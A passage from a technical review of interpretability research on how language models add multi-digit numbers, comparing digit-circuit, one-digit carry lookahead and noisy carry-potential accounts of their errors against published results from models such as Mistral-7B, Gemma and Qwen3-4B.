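| Units | 51% | 24% | 44% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 54% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51.5% |

These figures are for the best of seven thresholds in each case, so they are probably a little too high. They are still far above what we'd expect if the neurons handled all columns together, since changing only one digit is a very specific result.

However, the circuits are not fully separate. In OLMo 2 7B, disturbing the units circuit also added 11 percentage points to the probability of an answer with only the hundreds digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the units circuit lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 points but raised the combined probability of all possible mixtures of old and new digits by only 49. The other 30 points went to answers that no exchange of digits can produce. Disturbing the tens or hundreds circuit moved about 25 points to such answers.

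Some of those answers might come from a model that combines a rough size with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its two paths. If the units circuit for 341 + 230 = 571 received the activations from 341 + 518 = 859, separate digit circuits would produce 579. A model that outputs the number ending in 9 nearest its rough estimate would produce 569, which is 2 away from 571. The two methods give different answers whenever the new last digit is more than 5 away from the old one, so the same experiment could distinguish them if researchers counted answers like 569.

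The researchers also copied in activations from sums with a carry. When the units circuit of 347 + 231 = 578 received activations from 347 + 415 = 762, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units digit changed without a carry being added to the tens digit, which suggests that carries depend on a separate mechanism. If so, that mechanism could fail even when every digit circuit works.

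All of these wrong answers are artificial. Llama 3 8B got 100% of the carry-free sums right, so there were no natural errors to compare with the circuits.

### Four explanations for one wrong answer

The table applies four views of how a model adds to Levy and Geva's sum, for which the right answer is 833.

| What goes wrong | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A purely linear code for the total is slightly off | 831, 832, 834, 835 |
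| The long waves of a periodic code are off | 823, 843, then 813, 853 |
| One of three independent digits is wrong | Any answer with one digit changed, such as 633, 863 or 837 |
| The carry into one column is off by one | 823, 843, 733, 933 |

The last row follows from the column sums. The units add up to 23, so the tens column should receive a carry of 2. If it receives 1, the answer is 823. Wen and colleagues assume that errors in general work this way, with the column sum right and only the carry wrong.

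An answer of 823 fits every row except the first. The faults in the other three rows can all leave the last digit correct, and a carry fault always does, because no carry enters the units column. So the errors in multiples of ten that Zhou and colleagues reported are evidence against a purely linear code, but they can't distinguish periodic features from digit circuits.

Digit-by-digit computation is consistent with even a modest majority of errors being multiples of ten. If three digits are equally unreliable and only one is wrong at a time, two thirds of the errors are multiples of ten. The share is higher if the units digit is the most reliable.

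### Errors of 10, 30 and 90

The size of the error is more informative than its last digit. If the long waves are slightly off, errors of 10 should be the most common and larger ones increasingly rare. If a digit circuit instead fails by producing a random tens digit, 20% of the errors are 10 in either direction, and errors of 30 are nearly as common, at 16%.

Errors of 200, such as 633, also suggest a fault in a single digit, but they are a weaker test. The periods found in Llama 3.1-8B all divide 200, so a model with these periods could easily be off by 200 if it lost its information about rough size. An error of 30 is harder to produce, because the waves with periods of 20, 50 and 100 are all negative at a distance of 30 from their peaks.

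Digit circuits needn't fail at random, though. If each digit has its own circle, as Levy and Geva propose, a small fault in the tens digit turns a 3 into a 2 or a 4, and the error is again exactly 10. The two accounts then differ only where the digit circle wraps around from 9 to 0. If the correct answer is 95, a slip forward in the tens digit gives 5, an error of 90, while the same slip on a helix gives 105. A fair test would therefore use sums whose answers have a 9 or a 0 in the tens place.

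Digit circuits could also make errors cluster by digit pair. If the tens circuit handled 3 and 5 badly, every sum with those tens digits would be at risk. On a grid of two-digit operands, these sums would form a block of 100 neighbors, whereas a badly encoded 59 on a helix would put a line of sums at risk, those that include 59. Researchers could estimate a failure rate for each pair of digits in each column, 300 rates in all for three-digit numbers, and use them to forecast errors on hundreds of thousands of new sums. To predict errors from the mechanism, they would have to get those rates from the circuits, for example by finding the digit pairs that the neurons distinguish poorly. *Modular Arithmetic* measures how consistently the circuits respond to the same digit pair, but doesn't use this to predict mistakes.

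### What the published error counts show

GPT-J's errors are evidence against the idea that it gets digits wrong at random. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that nearly three quarters of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, whereas random digits would produce that error 20% of the time or less. This result is equally consistent with a helix and with digit circles. The paper's breakdown of errors doesn't separate the sums for which the two would predict different errors.

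In Llama 3 8B, 80% of errors have a single wrong digit, which is close to what independent digit failures would produce. Levy and Geva put the model's accuracy at adding seven two-digit numbers at about 50%. If three digits failed independently and equally often, each would have to be right 79% of the time to give that accuracy, and 78% of the wrong answers would have exactly one wrong digit. But answers off by exactly 10 would also have only one wrong digit about nine times out of ten. If accuracy rose to 90% on easier sums, independent failures would put the share of errors with one wrong digit at about 97%, so a share that stayed near 80% would count against independence.

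Levy and Geva proposed digit codes to explain scattered errors they had already seen. Their probes tested whether the codes exist, not whether faults in them cause the errors. They also asked Llama to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit. It failed on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. If Llama encoded only a number's size, pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest. But separate digit codes don't explain why it failed on those pairs more than twice as often as on pairs that differed in the tens.

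Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication errors look like carry faults in some columns but not in others. Its wrong tens digits nearly always have the right parity, which a carry that is off by one would change. But Bolton and colleagues found that 64% of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one, as a carry fault would imply. The parity result doesn't prove that the model has digit circuits, because a period-20 wave would also preserve the parity of the tens digit, which repeats every 20 numbers.

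The clearest evidence that digits don't fail independently comes from a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B IT. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) counts 3,329 wrong answers among 319,972 sums below 1,000. The units digit was wrong in 537 of them, the tens digit in 2,203 and the hundreds digit in 3,328. If the digits failed independently, the tens and hundreds would both be wrong in about 23 sums, but both were wrong in at least 2,202. At most about a third of the wrong answers can have only one wrong digit, compared with about 80% in Llama 3 8B.

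Errors of exactly 10 don't fit these counts either, since they would usually leave the hundreds digit correct. Part of the reason may be that Gemma 2 writes one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds, so a wrong first digit can affect the digits after it. A near miss can also change several digits at once, as when a model answers 399 instead of 400. But neither effect explains why the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of the failures. That digit depends on a carry from a column the model hasn't written yet.

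## Can a one-digit lookahead predict which operands fail?

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that models writing from left to right anticipate carries by looking only at the next column. Unlike the accounts discussed so far, this one lets us list risky operands before running the model on them. For three-digit numbers, we can identify these operands from the two tens digits alone.

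### Where the rule came from

Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each of the three answer digits from the residual stream just before the model wrote its answer. They used 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers for training and another 500 for testing. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, the probes recovered the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer. The researchers took this to mean that the models do not use the units column at this stage.

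That inference has a gap, because the model needs the carry from the units column, not the units digit of the answer. The digit alone doesn't determine the carry, since an answer ending in 2 could come from 1 + 1, which doesn't carry, or from 5 + 7, which does. A model could represent the carry without representing the digit, and these probes would largely miss it.

The proposed rule works as follows. Let $t_{i-1}$ be the column sum to the right of the digit being written and $k$ the number of operands. The model guesses the carry $\hat{c}_i$ from two candidates,

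$$\hat{c}_i \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}+c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}, \qquad c_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{9k}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

The first candidate assumes that no carry comes from the digits further right, and the second assumes that the largest possible carry does. If the two candidates match, the model uses that value; otherwise, it picks one of them at random with equal probability.

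With two operands, the largest possible carry, $c_{\max}$, is 1. The tens digits in 147 + 293 sum to 13, or 14 with a carry from the ones. Both give a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 4. The tens digits in 147 + 255 sum to 9, or 10 with a carry from the ones. The carry into the hundreds could therefore be 0 or 1, and the model writes 3 or 4 with equal probability.

The rule also implies that only the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum can be wrong. When the model writes the tens digit, only the units column remains, so looking one column ahead is enough. This fits the errors of Gemma 2 2B IT, nearly all of which included a wrong hundreds digit.

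### Five sets of a hundred sums

To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 two-operand sums that differ in where carries occur. They published results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in February 2025. In a version that November, they replaced Gemma-7B with the newer Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how many first digits each model got right.

| Tens column | Units carry? | Example | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
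|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 231 + 124 | Safe | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 8 or less | Yes | 236 + 125 | Safe | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | Guess | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 |
| 10 or more | No | 252 + 163 | Safe | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | Guess | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 |

The one-digit lookahead rule predicts where most of the failures occur. Across the four models, 168 of the 178 wrong first digits come from the two sets in which the tens digits add up to 9. The models failed on 21% of the sums in those sets and on less than 1% of the others.

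A simpler rule, "flag every sum that needs a carry", does much worse. It flags three of the five sets instead of two and finds only 88 of the 178 failures. It misses another 88 failures in sums like 256 + 142, which it treats as safe because nothing carries.

The rule predicted in advance where the errors would occur. The researchers knew that the models made mistakes, but the rule determined which sums went into which set, and the models' answers could have contradicted it. The results for the Gemma-2 models are better evidence because the rule was already public when they appeared.

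Knowledge of the task itself would be a harder baseline to beat. Anyone who has thought about adding from left to right could guess, without probing a network, that a column whose digits sum to 9 causes trouble. The mechanism adds the more specific claim that the model has information about the next column but none about the one after it. The location of the failures alone doesn't establish this, because a model with a two-column lookahead that read the second column unreliably would fail on the same sums.

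The rule is worse at predicting the complete wrong answer. For 246 + 155 = 401, a missed carry makes the first digit 3. If the model then applied the rule to the remaining digits, it would write 301, but Baeumel and colleagues report that models tend to write 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that starts with 4 tends to write 400. These answers are off by 10 and 2, while the rule implies errors of 100. The researchers noticed this pattern by reading the answers but don't count how often it occurs.

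### Do the models really toss a coin?

The models got between 68 and 94 first digits right in each of the two difficult sets, compared with about 50 expected from a coin toss.

A bias toward one answer can't explain the difference. Suppose a model has no information about the units column and predicts a carry 80% of the time when the tens digits sum to 9. With 100 sums per set, it would get 80 right in the set where the units carry and 20 in the set where they don't. The two scores should add up to about 100 for any such bias, provided the sets are alike in their other digits. The actual totals are 148 for Mistral-7B, 167 for Gemma-7B, 143 for Gemma-2-2B and 174 for Gemma-2-9B. Chance would move these totals by only about a dozen points.

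All four models therefore have some information about the units column when they write the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B does unexpectedly well when the units carry because it tends to write a carry in uncertain cases. This tendency could explain why it scored 94 in one set and 80 in the other, but not why both scores are so far above 50.

A column whose digits add up to 9 makes a sum harder, but the models often still get it right. Predicting an error on every such sum would be correct only 13% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and 28.5% for Gemma-2-2B. The rule doesn't distinguish the sums that will fail from the rest.

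### How often should two-operand sums fail?

Baeumel and colleagues also derive an error rate. The sum of two digits can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only one of them is ambiguous. They count each value equally:

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 97.4\%.$$

But the 19 values aren't equally likely. Only 0 + 0 gives 0, while ten pairs of digits (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on) give 9. With random digits, a column sums to 9 10% of the time, so the rule predicts 95% accuracy.

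The researchers' choice of sums barely changes this. Their operands run from 100 to 899 and their answers go no higher than 999, which allows 320,400 ordered pairs. The tens digits sum to 9 in 32,400 of these, or 10.1%. If the researchers drew pairs uniformly from this range, the rule's prediction is 94.9%. The published version still uses the calculation that treats the 19 possible sums of the tens digits as equally likely.

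The observed accuracies come from 5,000 sums per model, with either zero or one worked example in the prompt. The table gives the first-digit figures for both versions.

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, February | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-7B, February | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B, November | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, November | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, November | 98.8% | 99.2% |

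In February, Baeumel and colleagues wrote that 97.4% almost exactly matched the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The corrected figure is 94.9%. Only Mistral-7B's result without an example is still close to it, and the other three results are more than two points higher.

For Mistral-7B, the original match comes from two errors that cancel out. The calculation uses 5.3% as the share of ambiguous sums instead of the true 10.1%, and a 50% failure rate on those sums instead of the 26% measured in the two difficult sets. Multiplying 10.1% by 26% gives 2.6% errors and 97.4% accuracy, the same as the paper's figure.

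Mistral's actual accuracy without an example was lower than this, although the five sets also had no example. It was 94.6%, or about 270 wrong first digits in 5,000 sums. About 505 of these sums should be ambiguous, and a 26% failure rate on them would produce about 131 errors. The other 139 or so could come from sums that count as safe under the rule, or the ambiguous sums in this larger sample might have been harder than those in the five sets. Baeumel and colleagues don't break the larger sample down by column sum, so we can't tell. The five sets might therefore make the rule's account of where errors occur look more complete than it would be on ordinary random sums.

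The November version calls the rule an upper bound on accuracy. Gemma-2-9B exceeds even the uncorrected bound of 97.4%, with and without an example. A model that sees only one column ahead can also do better than the coin toss. When the tens sum to 9, the units carry in only 39% of the permitted pairs, because the limit of 999 excludes more sums with a carry. A model that never carried in these cases would get 96.1% of all first digits right, and no method without access to the units column could do better on average. Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B both exceed this limit. If the sampling was even, this confirms that they use information from beyond the next column.

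### From two operands to eleven

With more operands, a column can receive a larger carry, so more column sums are ambiguous. The tens digits in 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 sum to 28. The units can carry up to 3, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3. For four operands, the ambiguous column sums are 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. Baeumel and colleagues count 9 of 37 possible sums as ambiguous and predict 87.8% accuracy.

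Here too, the sums aren't equally likely, but the last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A column is ambiguous when its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time, so the rule predicts 85% accuracy. Adding four such numbers usually gives a four-digit answer, in which case the relevant column is the hundreds. The operands' digits in that column run only from 1 to 8, but the ambiguous share is still 30%.

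In general, for up to ten operands, the share is $(k-1)/10$ and the predicted accuracy is

$$1-\frac{k-1}{20}.$$

Each extra operand should therefore cost five percentage points. The table compares both predictions with the February results for prompts without an example.

| Operands | Paper's prediction | With random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
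| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 61.0% | 60% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

(The paper's last figure contains a slip, since its own formula also gives 55%.)

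For three to six operands, the correction brings the rule's predictions closer to both models' accuracy. The corrected prediction is within about two points of Gemma-7B for four and five operands, but ten points too high for Mistral-7B at six. From seven operands on, neither version of the rule matches the results. Mistral-7B's 5.4% accuracy on eleven operands is worse than picking a first digit from 1 to 9 at random. Limited lookahead does not explain most of the failures on long sums. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums this long in training.

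The predicted decline also depends more on the assumption that the model guesses at random between possible carries than on the one-digit lookahead. In a four-operand sum, for example, if the tens digits sum to 27, the carry into the hundreds column changes from 2 to 3 only if the units digits sum to at least 30, which happens 2% of the time with random digits. If the tens digits sum to 29, any carry from the units is enough to change it, and there is one 93% of the time. The two possible carries are close to equally likely only when the tens digits' sum ends in 8. A model that saw one column ahead and always chose the likelier carry would therefore get about 95% of hundreds digits right, compared with 85% for one that guessed at random. With ten operands, it would still get more than 90% right.

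So a one-digit lookahead implies a steep fall in accuracy only if the model also guesses badly. With one worked example, Gemma-7B got 96.5% of first digits right for three operands and 90.7% for four, both above the paper's supposed upper bound. These results are compatible with a model that looks one column ahead and guesses sensibly, but not with one that guesses by coin flip.

The multi-operand fit is also less clearly an advance prediction. Baeumel and colleagues tuned no parameters to match the curve, but they had measured the decline in accuracy before they formulated the rule, and they compared the rule with results on the same sets of sums. A sharper test would sort the four-operand sums by the last digit of the relevant column sum. The rule predicts equally high failure rates for 7, 8 and 9 and almost no failures for the other digits, while a model that used the more likely carry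 would fail mostly on 8.

### When a token holds three digits

Llama-3-8B got 99 or 100 first digits right in each of the five sets, including the two difficult ones. It outputs an answer such as 401 as a single token, and a column that sums to 9 within that token doesn't visibly reduce its accuracy. GPT-J also outputs the answer to a two-digit sum as one token, so the lack of a link between its errors and carries isn't evidence against the lookahead rule.

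Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama six-digit operands so that it would write its answer in two steps. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model first writes 223 and then 016. The last digit of 223 depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds column, where the digits sum to 9. If Llama looks ahead by one digit, it should often write 222 instead. If it takes the whole next token into account, it should have no more trouble than with 401.

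The test used three new sets of 100 sums. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry had to pass through a 9, as the rule predicts. The November version adds results for Llama-3-70B, which got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums with no carry, 67% with a carry directly from the hundreds, and 48% where the carry passed through a 9.

The last figure supports the rule, but the larger model also got about a fifth to a quarter of the digits wrong in sums with no carry. Its score fell by 12 points for direct carries, which one digit of lookahead should handle, although with 100 sums per set a drop of this size could be chance. No set contained sums whose hundreds digits added up to 9 without a carry, so we can't tell whether Llama guesses in these cases or leaves out carries that come from far away. Guessing would cause errors whether or not there was a carry,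 while leaving out distant carries would cause errors only when there was one.

Whether a column whose digits sum to 9 is likely to cause an error therefore depends on where the token boundary falls. Forecasting errors with the rule requires knowing both the operands and how the model splits them into tokens.

### A circuit for the carry

For the published version, Baeumel and colleagues looked for the lookahead inside Gemma-2-9B, reusing the digit-specific neurons found in *Modular Arithmetic*. When the model writes the hundreds digit, it has a clear circuit for the hundreds and a weaker one for the tens, but no separate circuit for the units.

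One experiment ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and replaced the activations of the tens circuit in layers 28 to 31 with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry. If the circuit supplies the carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6. Over 200 pairs like this, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit, which an extra carry would produce, rose by 48.8.

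This is good causal evidence that the model uses the next column. It doesn't show that the model uses only that column, because the intervention tests a direct carry, not a tens column that sums to 9. Gemma-2-9B is also the model with the most evidence that it can access the units. Copying activations from 246 + 155 into 246 + 152 would test whether it uses them, because the two sums differ only in the units and in whether the units carry.

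### How quickly does the information fade?

In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with longer chains of carries. In a chain of length 1, the next column carries directly. In a chain of length 4, the next three columns each sum to 9 and the fourth carries. They paired each kind of sum with look-alikes that have the same run of 9s but no carry at the end. For example, 35556 + 24447 carries all the way to the first digit, but 35556 + 24442 doesn't.

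When Mistral-7B writes a digit, a few attention heads in its middle layers attend to the two operand digits one column to the right, shifting one column with each digit. Wang and colleagues replaced what these heads read at the column where the carry starts. This changed the probability of the carried digit by up to 52 percentage points in a carry chain of length 1, but the largest effect of any head in a chain of length 2 was about 2 points.

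They also stopped the two most important heads from reading the next column. Gemma-7B's accuracy on direct carries fell from 99.3% to 1.5%, and nearly all its answers became the ones it would have written with no carry. This result agrees with the Gemma-2-9B experiment on how a model gets a direct carry, although the two experiments intervened on different components in different ways.

For longer chains, the models' accuracy was as follows.

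| Model | Direct carry | Chain of 4, carry | Chain of 4, no carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 30.0% | 80.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 80.6% | 37.3% |

The last two columns again add up to close to the 100 expected from a model whose lookahead doesn't reach the end of the chain: 110 for Mistral-7B, 92 for Llama2-7B and 118 for Gemma-7B. In the lookahead study, the totals with only one 9 in the chain were 148 for Mistral-7B and 167 for Gemma-7B. The comparison is rough because the addition problems here are longer and other mistakes also lower the scores, but it suggests that information about a carry gets weaker with distance instead of stopping after one column. Wen and colleagues propose a noisy carry signal, which would allow for such partial information.

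The models also tend to give different answers when looking ahead one digit doesn't determine the carry. On chains of 4, Mistral-7B usually leaves the carry out and Gemma-7B usually adds it. Based on this tendency, a prediction that Mistral-7B will fail on 35556 + 24447 and Gemma-7B on 35556 + 24442 would be right more often than not in both cases. The lookahead rule gives all these sums even odds. But researchers have to measure the tendency on earlier answers, since neither study derives it from a model's internals.

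These networks can also learn to look more than one digit ahead. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on sums with carry chains of up to 10. The model kept its method for short chains and developed a second one for longer chains, in which one attention head attends directly to the digits where the carry starts. Wang and colleagues suspect that another head directs it to those digits by checking whether columns sum to more than 9. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of chains of length 4 right and 91.7% of chains of length 10, but its accuracy dropped sharply on chains longer than it was trained on. For chains of up to 10, almost all the operands that the one-digit rule flags as risky would be false alarms for this model. Bie and colleagues found that columns of 9 and 10 still cause many errors in much larger models.

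## Does a noisy carry signal predict error rates better than a fixed rule?

The lookahead rule treats 140 + 250 and 147 + 255 as equally risky because the tens digits add up to 9 in both. But 40 + 50 is 10 short of the 100 needed to carry into the hundreds, while 47 + 55 is only 2 past it. Wen and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose that this distance from 100 determines how often a model fails. They think the model estimates what the columns to the right contribute, with a slight error, and rounds the estimate down to get the carry.

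### How close is a sum to carrying?

They call the exact contribution the carry potential. With $t_i$ again standing for the column sum in column $i$, the potential at that column is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{t_{i-j}}{10^j},$$

and the true carry is $\Phi_i$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9 and the units to 12, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the carry is 1.

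The model's own estimate is $\Phi + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. A mistake happens when $\varepsilon$ pushes the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z$, then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

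The first term is the chance of writing a digit one too low because the carry came out too small, and the second is the chance of writing a digit one too high. The error rate peaks at every whole-number value of $\Phi$ and is close to zero in between. Wen and colleagues compare the shape of this curve to a bathtub.

With a noise level of 0.05, the formula separates three sums that the lookahead rule treats alike:

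| Sum | Potential at the hundreds | Noise formula | One-digit lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 147 + 250 | 0.97 | 27% | 50% |
| 140 + 250 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |

The value 0.05 comes from a model adding three ten-digit numbers, so these percentages only illustrate the contrast. They aren't forecasts for three-digit sums.

"Noise" is also a slightly misleading word. Wen and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so the same sum always gets the same answer. The 34% therefore means that about a third of the sums with a potential of 1.02 should fail, not that a model would fail on 147 + 255 a third of the time. $\varepsilon$ stands for the differences among those sums that the formula leaves out.

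### Fitting the curve to Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes one digit per token. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes couldn't cause later ones.

One of their examples, which actually has twelve-digit operands, is

651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060.

The model wrote 131528 correctly and then a 9 instead of an 8. The part of the sum to the right of that digit comes to 899,060, so the potential is 0.899 and the noise formula gives an error chance of about 2%. The digit is safe under the lookahead rule, because the next column sums to 7 and the largest possible carry from further right, 2, would only bring it to 9. So the noise formula at least allows for this error, though it makes it very unlikely.

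In the last layer, the model's vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit it is about to write, and separate within each cluster by the true carry. Vectors for wrong answers tend to lie between clusters. Vectors for sums whose column sums end in the same digit form a path along which the potential rises steadily. Wen and colleagues took this as evidence for a continuous carry signal.

They then grouped all the digits by potential, calculated the error rate in each group and fitted the formula. The best fit had a noise level of about 0.05 and an $R^2$ of 0.80, so it accounts for 80% of the variation in error rate between groups.

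### What does an R² of 0.80 show?

Wen and colleagues estimated the noise from the same errors that they then used the curve to explain. The curve has only one adjustable number, so there is little danger of overfitting, and the formula fixes the peaks' positions and their height of 50% in advance. But they don't report fitting the noise on half of the sums and testing it on the other half, which would have been easy.

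A bigger problem is that the lookahead rule also produces a bathtub. With three operands, the rule guesses whenever the next column sum ends in 8 or 9. Sums with a potential near a whole number usually have such a column. With random digits, the two accounts imply roughly the following error rates:

| Distance from a whole number | One-digit lookahead | Noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
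| 0.05 | 44% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

The evidence for the noise account over the rule is therefore how narrow the peaks are, not that they fall at whole numbers. If the figure of 0.05 is right, Qwen3-4B must have information from beyond the next column, as the models in the lookahead study did.

The overall error rate, however, fits the lookahead rule better. With random digits, all fractional parts of the potential are equally common, and averaging the formula over them gives an error rate of about $0.8\sigma$. For a noise level of 0.05, that is 4% of digits. In the correction experiment described below, the same model got 13.7% of digits wrong on the same kind of sum, and 93% of the errors that Wen and colleagues classified were off by one. The noise would have to be about 0.16 to produce that many carry errors. The lookahead rule, which has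 no parameters to fit, predicts an error rate of 10%.

Wen and colleagues don't discuss this gap. Their sampling evened out the carries at one digit position, but that would raise the expected error rate there only to about 5%. The first and last digits of the answer, which they say don't follow the curve, may account for more of the gap. Someone who forecast errors from the published noise level would expect less than a third as many as the model made.

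### Which errors did the fit leave out?

The fit includes only digits that were off by one. This leaves out all other errors, which the formula can't produce and which would have counted against it. The effect is probably small when only 7% of errors are of other kinds. Still, Wen and colleagues found that errors in the column sum itself are scattered rather than concentrated at the boundaries, so including them would have raised the bottom of the bathtub curve.

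They also left out ranges of the potential that contain few sums. With three long operands, these are mainly the ranges near 0 and near 3, where the formula is wrong. Taken literally, the formula gives 100 + 200 a 50% chance of error because the potential is exactly 0, but that error would require a carry of minus one, which is impossible.

### More operands, more noise

Wen and colleagues fitted the noise again for sums of four and five numbers. The table also gives the share of digits that should be off by one at each noise level, and the share that the lookahead rule implies.

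| Operands | Fitted noise | Errors implied by the noise | Errors implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |

According to the noise account, the increase occurs because attention has to collect more digits and does so less precisely. But the account doesn't predict the size of the increase, so each row needs a new fit. A noise level measured on three operands would badly underestimate the errors on five. The lookahead rule predicts the whole column from the number of operands, but its predictions fail for seven or more operands.

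The effect of length is even less certain. Wen and colleagues say that longer numbers raise the noise, but they don't give fitted values for one model at several lengths. The larger Qwen3-8B had a noise level of 0.05 on twelve-digit numbers, and Google's Gemma-3-4B had 0.07 on ten-digit numbers, both with an $R^2$ of about 0.7. The same shape therefore appears in another model family, which supports the account, but these results can't isolate the effect of length because they come from different models.

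### Trying the formula on the lookahead study

We can roughly test the formula on the five sets of sums from Baeumel and colleagues, which were not used to fit it. If the digits in each set are otherwise random, we can average the formula over them with a noise level of 0.05 and compare the result with the combined failure rate of Mistral-7B and three Gemma models.

| Tens column | Units carry? | Lookahead rule | Noise of 0.05 | Observed |
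|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 8 or less | Yes | 0% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 9 | Yes | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| 9 | No | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| 10 or more | No | 0% | 3% | 0.5% |

For the two difficult sets, the noise formula predicts the error rates much more closely than the rule does, even though the noise level comes from a different model and task. It also explains why a few sums fail when the tens digits add up to 8 and the units carry. For example, 149 + 249 has a potential of 0.98.

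The formula does worse in the last row. It gives 150 + 250 even odds because the sum's potential is exactly 1, while the rule counts that sum as safe. About a fifth of the sums in this set should have tens digits that add up to exactly 10, and we'd expect about twelve failures among the 400 answers, but there were only two. These models seem to have more trouble with a column of 9 than with a column of 10, and the formula misses that difference because it depends only on distance from the threshold.

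A fixed rule that 21% of sums fail when the tens digits add up to 9 would match the table better than either account, but only because we took the 21% from the same answers. To test whether the potential predicts errors better than this rule, researchers would have to sort these sums by their units digits. Under the noise formula, 140 + 250 should almost never fail and 147 + 250 often should. Neither study reports failures sorted in this way.

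The formula also needs a correction for bias. In 35556 + 24447 and 35556 + 24442, the potentials at the first digit are 1.0003 and 0.9998, so both sums should have even odds of a carry. But as we saw, Mistral-7B tends to leave out the carry on chains like these, and Gemma-7B tends to add one. To match this, the noise would need a mean below zero for Mistral-7B and above zero for Gemma-7B.

### Pushing an answer over the threshold

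Wen and colleagues also intervened on the model. They chose sums whose column sum ends in 3, where Qwen3-4B should write 4 if the carry is 1 and 5 if it is 2. They took the average last-layer vector for correct 4s and for correct 5s, and used the direction from one average to the other to push individual vectors. This is how hard they had to push four examples before the digit changed:

| Digit written | Potential | Push needed |
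|---|---|---|
| 5, correct | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 5, should be 4 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 4, should be 5 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 4, correct | 1.62 | +0.5 |

The wrong answers changed more easily than the right ones, as expected if they lie just past a threshold. This is weaker evidence for a carry signal than it seems, because a last-layer direction from "write 4" to "write 5" also raises the logit of 5 relative to that of 4. The answer to any sum will change easily if those two logits are close, whatever the reason. A better test would apply the push around layer 24, where probes first recover the column sum and the carry, and check whether the later layers then produce a different digit.

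### Correcting digits with two probes

If the column sum is reliable and the carry is noisy, one can check each digit against both. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum from the final layer and another to read the carry potential. They then accepted any carry consistent with the potential, within a tolerance.

In the twelve-digit example, the column sum at the wrong digit is 18. Suppose the second probe reads a potential of 0.85 and the tolerance is 0.1. The range from 0.75 to 0.95 allows only a carry of 0, so the digit has to be 8, and the method replaces the 9. If the probe reads 0.95, the range extends to 1.05, a carry of 1 is also possible, and the 9 stays. (Both readings are invented.)

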